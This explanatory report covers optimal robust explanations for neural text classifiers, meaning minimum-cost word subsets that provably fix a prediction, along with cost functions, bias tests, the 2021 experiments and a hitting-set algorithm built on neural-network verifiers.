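# Optimal explanations for neural text classifiers: minimising length or another cost while keeping the prediction fixed

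## Explaining a text classifier's decision with a subset of its words

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed list of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. Most modern text classifiers are neural networks, which turn text into numbers and pass the numbers through layers of arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled examples. Anyone who has the network can inspect all of this arithmetic, but they will learn almost nothing from it about why the network classified a particular review as negative.

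One way to explain a classifier's prediction on a review is to list some of the review's words and claim that, as long as these words stay the same, the classifier will predict the same class whatever happens to the rest. From here on, an *explanation* is such a subset of the words of one input text. Before searching for a good explanation, we have to decide which changes to the other words are allowed and what makes one valid explanation better than another.

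### From words to a class

A neural network computes with numbers, so each word first becomes a list of numbers, its *word embedding*. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the idea to work from 1957 that rated words on pleasantness, intensity of emotion and degree of control, so that *heartbreak* became the point 2.5, 5.7, 3.6. Modern embeddings usually have many more numbers, and an algorithm learns them from which words appear near each other in large amounts of text. Words with similar meanings end up close together, so the nearest neighbours of *sweet* include *honey*, *candy*, *juice* and *chocolate*.

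How close two words' embeddings are depends on the training, though. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (NLP is natural language processing), La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) trained their embeddings on the sentiment task itself, which pulls together words that go with the same class. The training therefore affects what counts as a "small change to a word", which will usually mean a short move in the embedding space.

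In their chapter *Neural Networks*, Jurafsky and Martin show how a simple classifier processes the three-word review "dessert was great". The classifier looks up each word's embedding in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. It then either averages the three embeddings or joins them end to end into one long list. Joining preserves the word order, which averaging loses, but requires a larger network. La Malfa and colleagues joined the embeddings, using five numbers per word, so a 50-word review became a list of 250 numbers.

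A hidden layer then multiplies the list by a grid of learned weights and applies a non-linear function to the result. A second grid of weights produces one score per class, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Practical systems use more complex architectures, such as the transformer BERT, but they also start from embeddings and end with a score for each class.

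The hidden layer makes explanation difficult. It lets the effect of one word depend on which other words are present, so no single weight gives a word's contribution.

### Local explanations, and why they need a cost

A *local explanation* accounts for a classifier's prediction on one input, while a global explanation describes its behaviour on all inputs. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, distinguishes feature attribution, which gives every part of the input an importance score, from feature selection, which picks out a set of parts. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, do attribution, while the explanations in this report are selections.

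Unlike an importance score, such as 0.4 for *bad*, a selected set of words implies a specific claim about what the classifier would do if the other words changed, once the test is settled. That claim can turn out to be false.

An explanation can also be true but useless. If it includes every word of the text, nothing is left to change, so the prediction stays the same. This is useless as an explanation because it holds for any classifier and any text. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), a paper on classifiers for networks of linked items, notes that its own definition needs a minimality condition because the full input would otherwise always qualify.

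A *cost function*, chosen by the user, assigns a cost to each explanation, usually by adding up a positive cost for each word kept. If every word has the same cost, minimising cost is the same as minimising length. Unequal costs let the user steer the search away from words that would make a poor explanation even if they kept the prediction fixed.

La Malfa and colleagues argue that short explanations are preferable because they may apply to many other texts that share the same few words, and because people find them easier to interpret. The first reason more or less follows from the definition, since fixing fewer words means that more texts contain them. The second is a claim about readers, so mathematical analysis of the network cannot establish it.

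### Three tests of whether the words are enough

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, sort the existing methods by what they do with the words outside the explanation.

*Masking* is the option that needs the least computation. It replaces every left-out word with the same blank token, then runs the classifier once per candidate explanation to check whether the predicted class stays the same. For a transformer, the obvious blank is the MASK token that stood in for missing words during its original training. However, masking tests only one altered text per explanation, and a different blank could give a different result. A text full of blanks may also be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, in which case the output may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the sufficiency of the remaining words.

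A broader test repeatedly replaces the left-out words with random ones drawn from a stated distribution. The *precision* of an explanation is the probability that the prediction stays the same under these replacements, and the explanation passes if its precision reaches a level chosen beforehand, say 95%. Anchors, a popular method, uses this test to search for short explanations with high precision. The result depends on the distribution, because replacements that are likely in context under a language model test the classifier differently from words drawn at random from a dictionary. Even with a precision of 99%, some replacements can still change the predicted class.

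In the strictest test, the user declares a *perturbation set*, the set of values that a left-out word may take. A simple choice is every point within a fixed distance of the word's own embedding. The class must then stay the same for every allowed combination of values of the left-out words, a property called *prediction invariance*. An explanation that provably has this property over the declared set is a *robust explanation*.

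The set usually contains infinitely many points, so running the classifier on one point after another can never complete this test. The test requires a *verifier*, a program that either proves that a network's prediction holds over a set of inputs or returns an input that changes it. When the verifier checks an explanation, such an input is a *counterexample*, an allowed change to the left-out words that changes the prediction.

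Most points in such a perturbation set are not the embedding of any actual word, so the guarantee covers much more than word substitutions. It does not extend outside the set, so a natural replacement whose embedding lies just beyond the chosen distance could still change the predicted class.

A robust explanation passes the masking test if the blank lies inside the perturbation set. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a robust explanation also has a precision of exactly 1 if the random replacements all come from that set. But an explanation can pass the masking test or have a precision of 1 without being robust, because one blank, or even ten thousand random draws, can miss the single combination of values that changes the prediction.

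### A four-word example

For example, an invented classifier scores each review and predicts "positive" whenever the score is above zero. It gives "not a bad film" a score of 5, so it predicts "positive" with a margin of 5.

Now suppose that each word has a perturbation set, and that freeing a word, meaning letting it take any value in its set, can lower the score by at most the following amount:

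| Word | Largest possible drop in the score |
|---|---|
| not | 4 |
| a | 1 |
| bad | 3 |
| film | 2 |

When several words are free at once, their drops add up, and the class flips when the total reaches 5. An explanation is therefore robust if the drops of the words it leaves out total less than 5.

No single word is enough. Even *not*, the most influential of the four, leaves *a*, *bad* and *film* free, and together they can take 6 off the score. That leaves the six pairs, and one set of three words deserves a look as well:

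| Words kept | Words left out | Largest total drop | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | a, film | 3 | yes |
| not, film | a, bad | 4 | yes |
| not, a | bad, film | 5 | no |
| bad, film | not, a | 5 | no |
| a, bad | not, film | 6 | no |
| a, film | not, bad | 7 | no |
| a, bad, film | not | 4 | yes |

The shortest robust explanations are {not, bad} and {not, film}. Both have two words, so minimising length doesn't favour either, although most people would surely find {not, bad} the more natural explanation of a positive prediction.

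The example is simpler than a real network because its separate drops can be added up. This is also valid in a *neural additive model*, which passes each input through its own small network and sums the results. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use this property to rank the inputs by how far each can push the score towards the decision boundary. A quick search down the ranking then finds a smallest explanation. For the four-word review, this means keeping the words with the largest drops, first *not* and then *bad*, until the remaining drops add up to too little to change the prediction.

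This shortcut doesn't work for an ordinary text classifier, because its hidden layer mixes the words together. The mixing is more or less necessary, since *not* reverses the meaning of *bad* and a sum of separate contributions can't represent a reversal. The numbers in the example are also worst cases, so they show which explanations are robust but not how a blank token or a random replacement would change the score.

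### Cheapest and irreducible explanations

The set {a, bad, film} is not the shortest explanation, since a two-word one exists. Yet deleting any of its words would stop it from being an explanation, because freeing *a* as well as *not* raises the total drop to 5, and freeing *film* or *bad* instead of *a* raises it to 6 or 7, respectively.

An explanation like this is *irreducible*, meaning that removing any word makes it fail the test. A *minimum-cost explanation* meets a stricter requirement, since it passes the test and no other passing explanation has a lower cost. If every word has the same cost, it is a shortest passing explanation. When the test is robustness, La Malfa and colleagues call it an optimal robust explanation.

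Every minimum-cost explanation is irreducible, because removing an unnecessary word would leave a valid explanation with a lower cost. This requires every word to have a positive cost. Otherwise, a minimum-cost explanation could include an unnecessary word with zero cost. An irreducible explanation does not always have minimum cost, as {a, bad, film} shows. Of the sixteen possible subsets of the review, seven are robust, three of those are irreducible, and two of those three are shortest.

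To a reader, {a, bad, film} would look like a mistake as the explanation for a *positive* prediction. The subset is still sufficient, because when these words are held fixed, no allowed change to *not* can lower the score by more than 4, which is too little to change the prediction. Sufficiency concerns only how the classifier responds to allowed changes, so a sufficient subset may not read like a reason.

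The underlying ideas come from logic. Abduction is the search for hypotheses that would entail an observed fact, and a prime implicant is a set of conditions that guarantees a result but would no longer do so if any condition were removed. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) applied prime implicants to machine learning in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, and Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) applied abduction in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*.

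Shih and colleagues have an example in which the gap between irreducible and shortest appears without any numbers rigged for the purpose of this review. Their classifier decides university admissions from four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time application, a passed entrance exam and a good grade average. It admits an applicant when the estimated probability of admission is at least 0.50. An applicant with all four features gets 0.9971, and the decision has three irreducible explanations:

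- work experience and grades
- work experience, first-time application and exam
- first-time application, exam and grades

Keeping only work experience and grades, with the other two features set against the applicant, still gives a probability of 0.9057. The third explanation leaves out work experience, which lowers the probability to 0.6105, still enough for admission. This explanation needs all three of its features, because the probability drops to 0.2933 without the exam, 0.1438 without first-time status, and 0.0060 without the grades. As with {a, bad, film}, an explanation that omits a heavily weighted feature has to keep all the others to compensate.

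The number of irreducible explanations grows with the number of features. Shih and colleagues also explained a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican they found 30 irreducible explanations, only two of which had the shortest length of nine votes. Across all the classifier's decisions they counted 506 irreducible explanations, which used between nine and 13 votes, and only 35 used nine. So a method that stops at the first irreducible explanation it finds will often return one that is longer than necessary, though in this case by at most four votes.

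Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Irreducible explanations are called "subset-minimal" or "abductive explanations", and *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) adds the terms "PI-explanation" (PI for prime implicant) and "sufficient reason". Bassan and colleagues, in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, use "sufficient reason" for any subset that passes the test, reducible or not. Shortest explanations are called "cardinality-minimal" or "cardinally minimal".

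People settle for irreducible explanations mainly to save computing time. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that finding one takes a number of checks proportional to the number of features, roughly one per word. Finding a shortest one can take exponentially many, and when the checks test robustness, each is a hard problem for the verifier.

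## Optimal robust explanations: the cheapest words that provably fix the prediction

La Malfa and colleagues introduced *optimal robust explanations* (OREs) at the AI conference IJCAI in 2021. An ORE is a minimum-cost robust explanation. The user has to choose a perturbation set and a cost for each word, and either choice can completely change the explanation.

### The definition

Let F be the set of words in a text, x the text's embeddings joined into one long list, and M(x) the class that the classifier M predicts. Each word w has a perturbation set B(w), which contains w's own embedding. For a candidate explanation E, let A(E) be the set of *allowed alterations*: every input in which the words in E keep their embeddings and each other word takes any value in its own perturbation set. Then:

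- E is a *robust explanation* if M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in A(E).
- E is an *optimal robust explanation* if it is robust and no other robust explanation has a lower total cost. The total cost is the sum of C(w) over the words w in E, where C is the user's cost function and every C(w) is positive.

At least one ORE always exists, because keeping the whole text is robust. There may be several, if their costs tie.

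A robust explanation stays robust when words are added to it. With more words fixed, fewer can change, so A(E) shrinks. A prediction that was constant over the larger set is still constant over the smaller one. The bias test described below relies on this.

Some later work uses "optimal" in a weaker sense. *VeriX* (2022), a method for explaining deep neural networks, builds on the 2021 definition but calls any irreducible explanation optimal. The paper mentions the search for a smallest explanation only as an interesting further problem.

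### Two kinds of perturbation set

La Malfa and colleagues define two perturbation sets. The *ε-ball* contains every point within a distance ε of the word's embedding. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, each coordinate can change by up to ε, independently of the others.

The ε-ball comes from computer vision, where a small ε corresponds to a slight change in each pixel's brightness. For text, ε has no such natural interpretation. A radius of 0.05 might include several synonyms of one word but no alternatives to the next word in the sentence, depending on how close together the word embeddings are in each region of the space.

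The *k-nearest-neighbour box* is the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the embeddings of the k words closest to w. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with *film* at (0.2, 0.5), *movie* at (0.3, 0.4) and *cinema* at (0.1, 0.8). The box around these three words would run from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first number and from 0.4 to 0.8 in the second. It would also contain the corner (0.3, 0.8), which isn't the embedding of any word.

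Checking only the k words would mean listing every combination of them, and 15 choices for each of eight left-out words already give about 2.6 billion combinations. A verifier can avoid listing them if it has a lower and an upper bound for each input number, which a box provides. La Malfa and colleagues used boxes for most of their experiments because verification was faster and k was easier to interpret and tune than ε.

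The box can be much larger than the group of words inside it. Jia and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), warn that such boxes may be loose, especially when the embeddings are pre-trained and fixed. A loose box is still safe, because a prediction that holds over the whole box holds for every combination of the neighbouring words. But if the prediction fails somewhere in the box, the counterexample may be a point like (0.3, 0.8) that matches no real word, and the explanation may then have to keep a word that no real substitution requires.

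The choice of distance also affects the box. Rhiannon Falconmore (2022), who co-wrote the 2021 paper under the name Michelmore, gives more detail in a doctoral thesis, *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety of AI Applications*. Falconmore finds neighbours by cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. Two words can therefore be close by this measure but far apart in the embedding space, which stretches the box.

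### Why the changes have to be bounded

The abductive explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues had no such limits, so a left-out feature could take any value. The researchers tested them on tabular datasets with nine to 32 features, where irreducible explanations kept about 60% of the features on average. In nine of the 12 datasets, at least one input needed every feature.

Word embeddings make the problem worse because an unbounded change could move the embedding of a word outside the explanation far from every word in the vocabulary. Very few networks would keep the same prediction after such a change, so guaranteeing it would usually require including the whole text.

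Even modest bounds can have this effect. La Malfa and colleagues report that for the ten-word review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest robust explanation is the entire review at ε = 0.1, and so it must also be the entire review at any larger ε. A later section covers how quickly explanations grow with ε and k.

An abductive explanation is a set of fixed features that, together with a logical description of the network, implies the prediction. La Malfa and colleagues add the bounds to the statement to be implied, which becomes "if every word stays inside its perturbation set and the network computes its output as described, then the class is the predicted one." Outside the bounds, the "if" part is false, so the statement holds automatically. An ORE is therefore an ordinary abductive explanation of this modified statement, and existing algorithms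 for finding low-cost abductive explanations can be adapted to find it.

### Choosing what each word costs

Ignatiev and colleagues allowed for a cost function in their formal definition but gave every feature a cost of 1. La Malfa and colleagues let the user choose the costs.

Positive word costs make every ORE irreducible, as with any minimum-cost explanation, but only if an explanation's cost is the sum of its words' costs. If it were the average cost per word, adding a low-cost word could lower it, so an ORE could contain unnecessary words.

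In the review "not a bad film", the robust explanations were those whose left-out words could lower the score by less than 5 in total. Now let *not* cost 3 and each of the other words 1. A user might do this because *not* appears in reviews of every kind and seems uninformative on its own. The three irreducible explanations then cost:

| Explanation | Cost if every word costs 1 | Cost if *not* costs 3 |
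|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 2 | 4 |
| not, film | 2 | 4 |
| a, bad, film | 3 | 3 |

The other four robust explanations all contain *not* and at least two more words, so they cost 5 or 6. The optimum is now {a, bad, film} instead of the two-word explanations. This happens whenever *not* costs more than 2, because a two-word explanation costs 1 more than *not*, while {a, bad, film} costs 3.

Most readers would find the new optimum worse. A higher cost for *film* would have been more useful. If *film* costs 1.5 and the other words cost 1, {not, bad} is the only optimum, because it costs 2, while {not, film} costs 2.5 and {a, bad, film} costs 3.5.

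Changing the costs does not affect which explanations are robust, only which of the irreducible ones is optimal. A user can make any irreducible explanation the only optimum by giving each of its words a cost of 1 and every other word a cost higher than the explanation's length. Any robust explanation that uses an outside word then has a higher total cost, and no smaller subset of the chosen words is robust. A user who sets the costs after seeing the candidates can therefore obtain whichever irreducible explanation looks best, which is a good reason to fix the costs beforehand.

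### Forcing words in or out

La Malfa and colleagues also let the user require certain words in the explanation (an *include constraint*) or forbid certain words (an *exclude constraint*).

An include constraint always has a solution, because adding the required words to any robust explanation keeps it robust. The result may be reducible, though. If all words have equal cost and the explanation of "not a bad film" has to include *a*, the shortest options are {not, a, bad}, {not, a, film} and {a, bad, film}, and the first two would still be robust without *a*. Include constraints are mainly useful for repairing an explanation from another method, such as Anchors, by adding the fewest words that make it robust.

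An exclude constraint may have no solution. For "not a bad film", we can exclude *bad* and keep {not, film}, or exclude *film* and keep {not, bad}. We can't exclude both, because changing both words can lower the score by 5, which is enough to flip the class even with *not* and *a* fixed.

An algorithm that handles costs can handle exclude constraints without modification. The user gives each forbidden word a cost greater than the total cost of all the permitted words, so any explanation without forbidden words costs less than any explanation that contains one. If the lowest-cost robust explanation still contains a forbidden word, then every robust explanation contains at least one.

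To exclude *bad* and *film* in this way, we assign each a cost of 3 and assign a cost of 1 to both *not* and *a*. The lowest-cost robust explanations are now {not, bad} and {not, film}, each with a total cost of 4. Both contain a forbidden word, so the constraint has no solution.

### Testing a decision for bias

Exclude constraints can reveal whether a decision depends on words that should be irrelevant, such as the name of a film's director. The idea comes from *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, where Darwiche and Hirth (2020) call a decision *biased* if changing only its protected features could change the outcome. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every irreducible explanation of it contains a protected feature.

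In one of their examples, a college admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions, which are passing the entrance exam, being male and coming from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected features. Bob is a man with good grades and a rich hometown who did not pass the exam. His admission has two irreducible explanations, {good grades, male} and {good grades, rich hometown}. The decision is biased even though the two explanations share no protected feature, because a woman from a poorer town with the same grades and exam result would be rejected.

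Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission also has two irreducible explanations, {good grades, passed exam} and {good grades, rich hometown}. The decision to admit her is unbiased, because her grades and exam result are enough whatever her gender or hometown. But an algorithm that minimises length could return either explanation, and anyone who saw only the second might wrongly conclude that her admission depended on her hometown.

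A protected feature in one irreducible explanation does show that the *classifier* is biased, meaning it would make a biased decision about some applicant. In Lisa's case, the classifier would treat two women who had good grades but hadn't passed the exam differently if one came from a rich hometown and the other didn't.

La Malfa and colleagues adapt the definition to text by allowing only changes within the perturbation sets. A decision is biased if an allowed change to the protected words alone alters the predicted class. They prove that this happens exactly when every robust explanation includes at least one protected word.

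The proof needs only one candidate explanation, the set of all unprotected words. If this set is robust, it is an explanation that avoids P, and no alteration of P alone can change the class. If it isn't robust, some alteration of P alone changes the class, and no robust explanation can avoid P. Any that did would be a subset of the unprotected words, and adding the rest of those words would keep it robust, so the full set would have been robust too.

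A single call to the verifier therefore settles the question, without a search for the lowest-cost explanation. The verifier checks whether the class can change when every unprotected word is fixed and the protected ones vary. The search can still show how many protected words are needed to fix the prediction, because if each has the same very high cost, the optimum contains as few of them as possible.

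The result of a bias test depends on which words are protected. In "not a bad film", changing *bad* alone can lower the score by 3 and changing *film* alone can lower it by 2, but neither is enough to change the decision, so it is unbiased with respect to each word. Changing both words can change the decision, so it is biased with respect to the pair. An auditor who tested names one at a time could miss this kind of dependence.

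Falconmore also notes that the test detects only direct bias, not *proxy bias*, in which an unprotected feature stands in for a protected one. A classifier that had learned a bias against one director could base its predictions on the titles of that director's films, and the test would miss this unless the titles were also protected.

### The 2021 experiments

La Malfa and colleagues tested OREs on sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. They used sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), tweets, and longer film reviews from IMDB.

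| Dataset | Words per text | Network parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 10–50 | 1,300–10,000 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Twitter | 10–50 | 3,000–18,000 | 0.77–0.81 |
| IMDB | 25–100 | 5,000–17,000 | 0.69–0.81 |

The experiments covered 40 texts from each dataset, half positive and half negative, chosen to include strongly worded texts and some that classifiers often get wrong, such as double negations and reviews with mixed feelings. Because the sample was not random, the results are better evidence of what OREs can reveal than of how they behave on typical text.

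The networks had three to six layers. Some were fully connected, with each unit receiving input from every unit in the previous layer, and others were convolutional, applying the same small filter along the text. BERT has more than 100 million parameters, several thousand times as many as the largest of these networks. La Malfa and colleagues describe their five-number embeddings as the best trade-off between accuracy and the guarantees they needed to provide. IMDB reviews can run to over 2,300 words, but the networks received at most 100.

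La Malfa and colleagues judged most of the explanations to be compact and consistent with the predicted sentiment. More accurate networks, and networks that took more words as input, tended to have more sensible explanations. Explanations for weaker networks sometimes included words such as *film* and *and*, which they attribute to shortcomings of the classifier.

That attribution is plausible, since the words in an ORE do fix the prediction, even when one of them is *and*. But an odd word can also appear because the perturbation box is loose or because the choice between explanations of equal cost was arbitrary. The 2021 paper assesses the explanations by inspection and doesn't separate these causes.

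### Costs other than length

The 2021 paper reports no comparison between length and any other cost. The closest it comes is the bias tests, where the exclude constraints can be written as very high costs. Falconmore's thesis fills this gap by comparing equal costs with three alternatives:

- The *simple* cost makes padding, stand-alone punctuation and words without an embedding prohibitively expensive. Every other word costs 1. (Padding is the blank tokens that fill up a network's input when a text is too short.)
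- The *probabilistic* cost of a word is 1 divided by the probability that a text containing the word gets the same prediction as the text being explained. Words that usually go with the predicted class are therefore the cheapest.
- The *hybrid* cost makes padding and words without an embedding prohibitively expensive, and uses the probabilistic cost for everything else.

Falconmore then listed every ORE for each text, which revealed how often the costs tie:

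| Cost function | Average number of OREs, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 32.67 | 29.34 | 12.82 |
| Simple | 22.44 | 17.26 | 10.19 |
| Probabilistic | 16.56 | 6.95 | 5.30 |
| Hybrid | 9.78 | 4.17 | 3.64 |

At ε = 0.05, a text had about 29 shortest explanations on average. A user who asks for *the* shortest explanation will see one of these, and which one depends on the details of the search. Falconmore regards fewer OREs as an advantage because the user has less to read. But the other explanations are just as robust as before, so a user who sees only four may overestimate how special those words are.

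The probabilistic cost clearly helped on the review "it is a satisfying summer blockbuster and worth a look". When all words had equal cost, each word except *worth* was an ORE on its own, including *it* and both occurrences of *a*. With the probabilistic cost, only *satisfying*, *summer*, *blockbuster* and *look* remained OREs.

The results for "... spellbinding fun and deliciously exploitative" are less convincing. When all tokens had equal costs, there were 13 OREs of two tokens each, some consisting entirely of padding. The simple cost removed the padding and the ellipsis, but it produced ten OREs, which are all the possible groups of three from the five words. The network's prediction apparently depended on how many words stayed fixed and hardly at all on which ones. The probabilistic cost narrowed the ten to six, all containing *and*. Falconmore presents this as an improvement, but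 *and* is surely the least informative word in the review.

The figures for that example also contain an error. Falconmore gives the six explanations a cost of 2.92, but three words should cost at least 3, because no probability exceeds 1 and so each word should cost at least 1.

There is a similar problem with "strange funny twisted brilliant and macabre", which Falconmore uses to show that the simple cost removes padding. Equal costs gave five OREs of six tokens, all with some padding. The simple cost gave one ORE, listed as the six actual words, with a total cost of 106. If those words were robust alone, they would have been a sixth ORE at equal costs, since they are also six tokens long. A total of 106 would make sense for six words and one padding token with a cost of 100. So the padding was probably still necessary, and the listing leaves it out.

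It is also not entirely clear which of the 2021 results minimised length. Falconmore reprints the running times of one of the 2021 paper's two algorithms and states that they were measured with the simple cost, but the 2021 paper doesn't mention this.

### What the explanations revealed about the networks

La Malfa and colleagues give three examples of biased decisions, all from fully connected networks that received only ten words. Two of the texts begin "Austin Powers in Goldmember has the right stuff for silly" and "Star/producer Salma Hayek and director Julie Taymor have infused Frida". In both cases, no robust explanation was possible without the proper names.

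The Salma Hayek example is weaker evidence than the Austin Powers example because it used boxes around 375 neighbours rather than 27. A larger box allows more alterations, so it is more likely to contain one that flips the class, and a box that spans 375 words will include many points that are nothing like a name.

The third text was "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", with an ε-ball of radius 0.05. The ORE consisted of *Whether*, *or*, *are*, *enlightened*, *by*, *any* and *Derrida*, even though *Derrida* had been marked for exclusion. By the bias test, moving the embedding of *Derrida* by at most 0.05 can therefore change the prediction, even with the other nine words fixed.

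This proves that the prediction depends on the name, but not that the network has learned anything about Derrida in particular. The prediction may be so close to the decision boundary that a small change to any of several words would flip it. The ORE rules this out for *not*, *you* and *of*, which can all vary at once without changing the prediction. Running the same single-word query on the other six words would show whether *Derrida* is unusual.

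OREs can also help explain why a network misclassifies a text. One fully connected network labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. From its ORE, La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the network failed to process *not* and *dreadful* as a double negation and treated *not* as a sign of a negative review. A network for tweets labelled "Morning!! Beautiful isn't it! What you got planned for today?" as negative. They attribute this error to the same oversensitivity to strongly polarised words. As possible remedies, Falconmore suggests more balanced training data or stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from relying too heavily on particular inputs.

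The diagnosis is reasonable, but the ORE alone doesn't establish it. An ORE identifies words that are enough to fix the prediction, but doesn't show whether each word makes a positive prediction more or less likely. {not, bad} was a robust explanation for a *positive* prediction on "not a bad film", where the classifier had handled the negation correctly. A network that handles a double negation correctly and one that mishandles it could therefore have the same explanation and differ only in the predicted class. Finding out what *not* contributes would require changing it and checking the score. The failure was also specific to that network, since a convolutional network in the same study classified the sentence correctly.

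## Two exact algorithms for finding the cheapest explanation

The obvious way to find an ORE is to test subsets of the words, cheapest first, and stop at the first robust one. But a text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, so a 25-word review has more than 33 million, and each test calls the verifier. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, tried this kind of search on tabular data with equal costs. With eight features, it found a shortest explanation for every input. Within the time limit, it finished on only 14 of 61 inputs with 13 features, and on none of 200 with 20 features.

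La Malfa and colleagues use two algorithms that can skip most of the subsets. The *hitting set* algorithm collects counterexamples and uses them to work out which words an explanation must include. *Branch and bound* looks for the group of words with the highest total cost that can vary together without changing the prediction, and the remaining words form the explanation. Both algorithms are exact, so if either finishes, it returns a cheapest robust explanation.

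### What the verifiers contribute

Both algorithms use a verifier to check whether a given explanation is robust. La Malfa and colleagues used two verifiers, Marabou and Neurify, on networks built from *ReLUs* (rectified linear units). A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. If we knew which ReLUs had positive inputs, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard linear solver could determine whether any point in the perturbation sets changes the class. But 100 ReLUs have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of positive and non-positive inputs, far too many to solve one by one. The verifier does not need to compute the softmax function at the end of the network, as Ignatiev and colleagues noted in 2018, because softmax never changes which class has the highest score.

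Marabou searches for an input that stays within the perturbation sets but gets a different class. It first calculates the range of possible inputs to each ReLU, which often settles whether the ReLU's input is positive. If a ReLU remains undecided, Marabou can split the problem into two cases, one for each sign of that ReLU's input, and it drops a case as soon as the constraints contradict each other. If every case ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe this search as sound and complete, meaning that its answers are correct and that it always reaches one given enough time. The 2021 experiments used the 2019 version of Marabou. Its developers have since replaced the default search procedure and made one preprocessing step about 60 times faster, so the running times reported below would probably be shorter today.

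Neurify, introduced by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, starts by approximating the network. It replaces each undecided ReLU with two straight lines that bound its output from below and above. The approximate network can produce every output that the real one can, and some others. So if the class never changes in the approximation, it never changes in the real network either.

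If the class changes in the approximation, the linear solver returns an input where this happens, and Neurify runs the real network on it. If the class changes there too, the input is a counterexample. Otherwise, Neurify chooses an undecided ReLU with a large influence on the output, splits it into its two cases and tries again.

La Malfa and colleagues found that Marabou was fast on fully connected networks but needed a lot of memory for convolutional ones, where Neurify was more efficient. Neurify accepts inputs only as square two-dimensional grids, which is awkward for text.

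### Proposing sets that hit every counterexample

A *hitting set* for a collection of lists contains at least one item from every list. For example, {not, bad} is a hitting set for the lists {not, a} and {bad, film}, but {not, a} is not, because it contains nothing from the second list.

The algorithm keeps a collection of lists, one for each counterexample found so far, and each list contains the words that the counterexample changes. The collection starts empty. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

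1. Find the cheapest hitting set for the collection, and propose it as an explanation.
2. Ask the verifier whether the prediction holds when the proposed words stay fixed and all the others vary.
3. If the verifier proves that it does, stop and return the proposal.
4. Otherwise, take a counterexample, add the list of words it changes to the collection, and go back to step 1.

Ignatiev and colleagues used this loop in 2018 to find shortest explanations for neural networks, and La Malfa and colleagues adapted it to find OREs. (The prose in their appendix gets the stopping condition backwards, but their pseudocode matches the steps above.)

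The method is called the *implicit* hitting set algorithm because it finds only the counterexample lists it needs, without writing out the full collection, which could be enormous.

Step 1 is itself a hard problem, but it involves only lists of words and their costs, not the network. Ignatiev and colleagues used a MaxSAT solver for this step, a program that satisfies every compulsory logical constraint while keeping the total cost of violated optional ones as low as possible. The compulsory constraints require the proposal to include at least one word from every list, and each optional constraint is to leave out one word.

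### Why the first robust proposal is the cheapest

Suppose a counterexample changes the predicted class by altering only the words in a list K. If an explanation E contains none of those words, the counterexample leaves every word in E at its original embedding and keeps every other word inside its perturbation set. This makes it an allowed alteration for E, so E isn't robust. Every robust explanation must therefore contain at least one word from K.

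The same argument applies to every counterexample, so every robust explanation is a hitting set for the whole collection. The algorithm always proposes the cheapest hitting set, so no robust explanation can cost less than the current proposal. If the proposal is robust, it must be an ORE.

The loop also has to end. Each new counterexample leaves the proposed words unchanged, so the proposal contains none of the words on the new list and the algorithm can never propose it again. There are finitely many subsets to propose, although in the worst case the algorithm tries exponentially many.

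If the user stops the search before it finishes, the last proposal still gives a lower bound on the cost of the cheapest explanation, but no explanation, because every proposal so far has failed.

The proof assumes that the verifier's proofs and counterexamples are all correct. If the verifier wrongly reported a proof, the result might not be robust. A false counterexample would add a list to the collection that some robust explanations don't hit, and the algorithm might then miss the cheapest one, so it matters that Neurify tests each candidate counterexample on the real network.

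### The four-word review again

In "not a bad film", the largest possible drops in the score are 4 for *not*, 1 for *a*, 3 for *bad* and 2 for *film*, and a total drop of 5 flips the class. If every word costs 1, the algorithm can run as follows:

| Proposal | Cost | Largest drop from the other words | Words changed by the counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 10 | not, a |
| not | 1 | 6 | bad, film |
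| not, bad | 2 | 3 | no counterexample |

After the first counterexample, {not} and {a} are equally cheap hitting sets, and in this run the algorithm chooses {not}. After the second, four pairs hit both lists. Two of them, {not, bad} and {not, film}, are robust, so the choice between them is arbitrary. If the algorithm had chosen {a, bad} or {a, film}, the verifier would have returned another counterexample and the loop would have continued.

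Now let *not* cost 3 and each of the other words 1:

| Proposal | Cost | Largest drop from the other words | Words changed by the counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 10 | not, a |
| a | 1 | 9 | bad, film |
| a, bad | 2 | 6 | not, film |
| a, film | 2 | 7 | not, bad |
| a, bad, film | 3 | 4 | no counterexample |

The algorithm now avoids *not* as long as it can find a lower-cost hitting set. By the last row, the explanations {not, bad} and {not, film} also hit all four lists, but each has a cost of 4.

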